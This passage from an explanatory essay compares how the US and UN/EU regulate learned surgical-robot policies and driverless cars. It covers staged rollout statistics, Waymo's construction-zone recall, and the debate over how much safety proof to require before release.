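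The board also decides how to roll out a release. It can leave new conditions such as denser fog out of the ODD, install the software on a few cars at a time, limit the fleet's total mileage, and allow more miles in cities the company knows well. Limiting mileage directly limits harm. If a new version might cause at most one serious injury per million miles, it will cause at most 0.2 on average over 200,000 miles.

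Expanding in stages provides less protection if a company has no other evidence of safety. After n trials without harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n. If the company then runs another n trials, the expected number of people harmed in them could be as high as n × 3/n = 3, however large n is. To keep that number no higher than 0.3, each stage can add only a tenth of the trials already completed. After ten uneventful operations, the next stage would be one patient. Nobody expands that slowly, so companies and surgeons rely on earlier evidence and on warning signs that occur more often than harm, such as a car braking hard or a surgeon taking over from the robot.

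### The routes compared

| | Surgical policy in the United States | Driverless car in the United States | Driverless car under UN or EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof before first use | The company gives the FDA bench and animal results before a study in patients, and the study's results before sale | The company certifies its own vehicle, and some states require a permit | The company gives an approval authority its safety case, audits and test results |
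| Wider exposure | A small study, a larger one, then sale for one intended use | The company sets the pace within its state permits | The company sets the pace within the approved conditions |
| Finding a defect | Reports from manufacturers and hospitals | Company monitoring, crash reports, complaints and federal investigations | Monitoring by the company, with reports to the authority |
| Verifying a fix | The company follows its change plan or submits a new application | The company tests the fix, and regulators can investigate again | The company tests the fix, and the authority reviews changes that affect the approval |

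American regulators do most of their checking of surgical devices before sale and of cars afterwards. This partly suits the evidence available for each. A robotaxi company records every mile, so regulators can calculate rates and notice a new pattern within weeks. Hospitals report some failures of surgical robots, but nobody systematically counts the successes. A robot that runs a learned policy already has to log its images and commands, so its manufacturer could report both successes and failures. Regulators could then detect a defect when surgeons start taking over more often, instead of waiting for injuries.

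Verifying a fix is difficult in both fields. Waymo finished updating its cars to recognise construction zones on 29 June 2026, and the recall filings list no further entries until 1 October. After 94 days without an entry, the usual calculation puts the rate at no more than about one a month. There were 11 over the next 40 days. The calculation assumes that entries are independent and conditions stay the same, but these entries came in clusters, and conditions changed as Waymo gradually returned to freeways over the summer. A regulator who relied on the 94-day record would have accepted an incomplete fix. Testing the updated cars on a track with dozens of differently marked closures might have revealed the problem earlier.

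A surgical team has fewer chances to make this mistake because it has fewer operations to count. After a bile duct injury, the team will probably have to verify the fix on organs with the anatomy that caused the injury and assume the result also holds in patients.

### How much proof to require

People who want driverless cars released sooner argue that delay also kills. If a machine already causes less harm than the average human driver, every mile a person drives in its place adds to injuries. Kalra and Groves made this argument in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. They modelled many possible futures and found that releasing cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers generally saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Tesla told Fox News that the SELF DRIVE Act, from which it would benefit commercially, "will save American lives".

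Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. At that rate, if regulators had kept the fleet off city streets for a year in which it would have driven 200 million miles, there might have been about 40 more such crashes. This estimate assumes that people would have made the same journeys by car. Koopman and Widen point out that robotaxis may also attract passengers from public transport, which is much safer than driving, and every such passenger reduces the benefit.

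The argument also depends on knowing that the machine is better, which a company can't learn from road data until it has driven the miles. When Waymo began, there was no evidence of a lower injury rate. The early releases look justified now partly because they turned out well.

Koopman and Widen mainly object that a better average can hide new kinds of harm. They imagine a system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 100 people died before, including 20 pedestrians, 50 would die now, including 40 pedestrians. Most people would probably reject that trade even though it saves 50 lives. They propose treating safety as a set of constraints, including lowering total risk, obeying stop signs and not shifting risk onto emergency workers.

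Waymo's injury data show nothing like Koopman and Widen's pedestrian example. Crashes with pedestrians fell by more than the average. Their objection is stronger for harms that the statistics omit. They note that San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents with robotaxis, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. Nobody has conclusively linked any of these incidents to an injury, but robotaxi crash records don't include delays to fire engines.

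Critics also point out that a patient in a trial of the clip policy can ask about the risks and refuse, while a road worker can't refuse to share the road with a robotaxi and may never ride in one. Supporters can reply that the worker never agreed to human drivers either, some of whom are drunk. That is a good answer to the demand that bystanders face no new risk, but a weaker one to the demand that someone accountable to them should decide, as legislators and police already do for human drivers through licences and traffic law. Even in surgery, the patient's consent isn't enough, because an ethics committee has to approve the study first. A public permit process is the nearest equivalent on the road, so a law that takes power from the states should set up a comparable federal process.

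Demanding statistical proof of safety for every group of bystanders would go too far. If pedestrians account for a sixth of road deaths, a fleet would need to drive about 1.65 billion miles without killing one to show that it matches human drivers. That would take roughly eight years at Waymo's present rate, and far longer for road workers. Regulators can require specific behaviour much sooner. For example, they can require a car to pass track tests with closed lanes before it may use freeways, and still let it operate on the streets where its record is good.

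The case against waiting is much weaker in surgery for now. No published trial shows that a learned policy operates more safely than a surgeon, and a patient who isn't treated by the policy usually gets a surgeon instead. The case could become stronger in places where people die because no surgeon is available, but a policy that still needs a surgeon at the table wouldn't help them.
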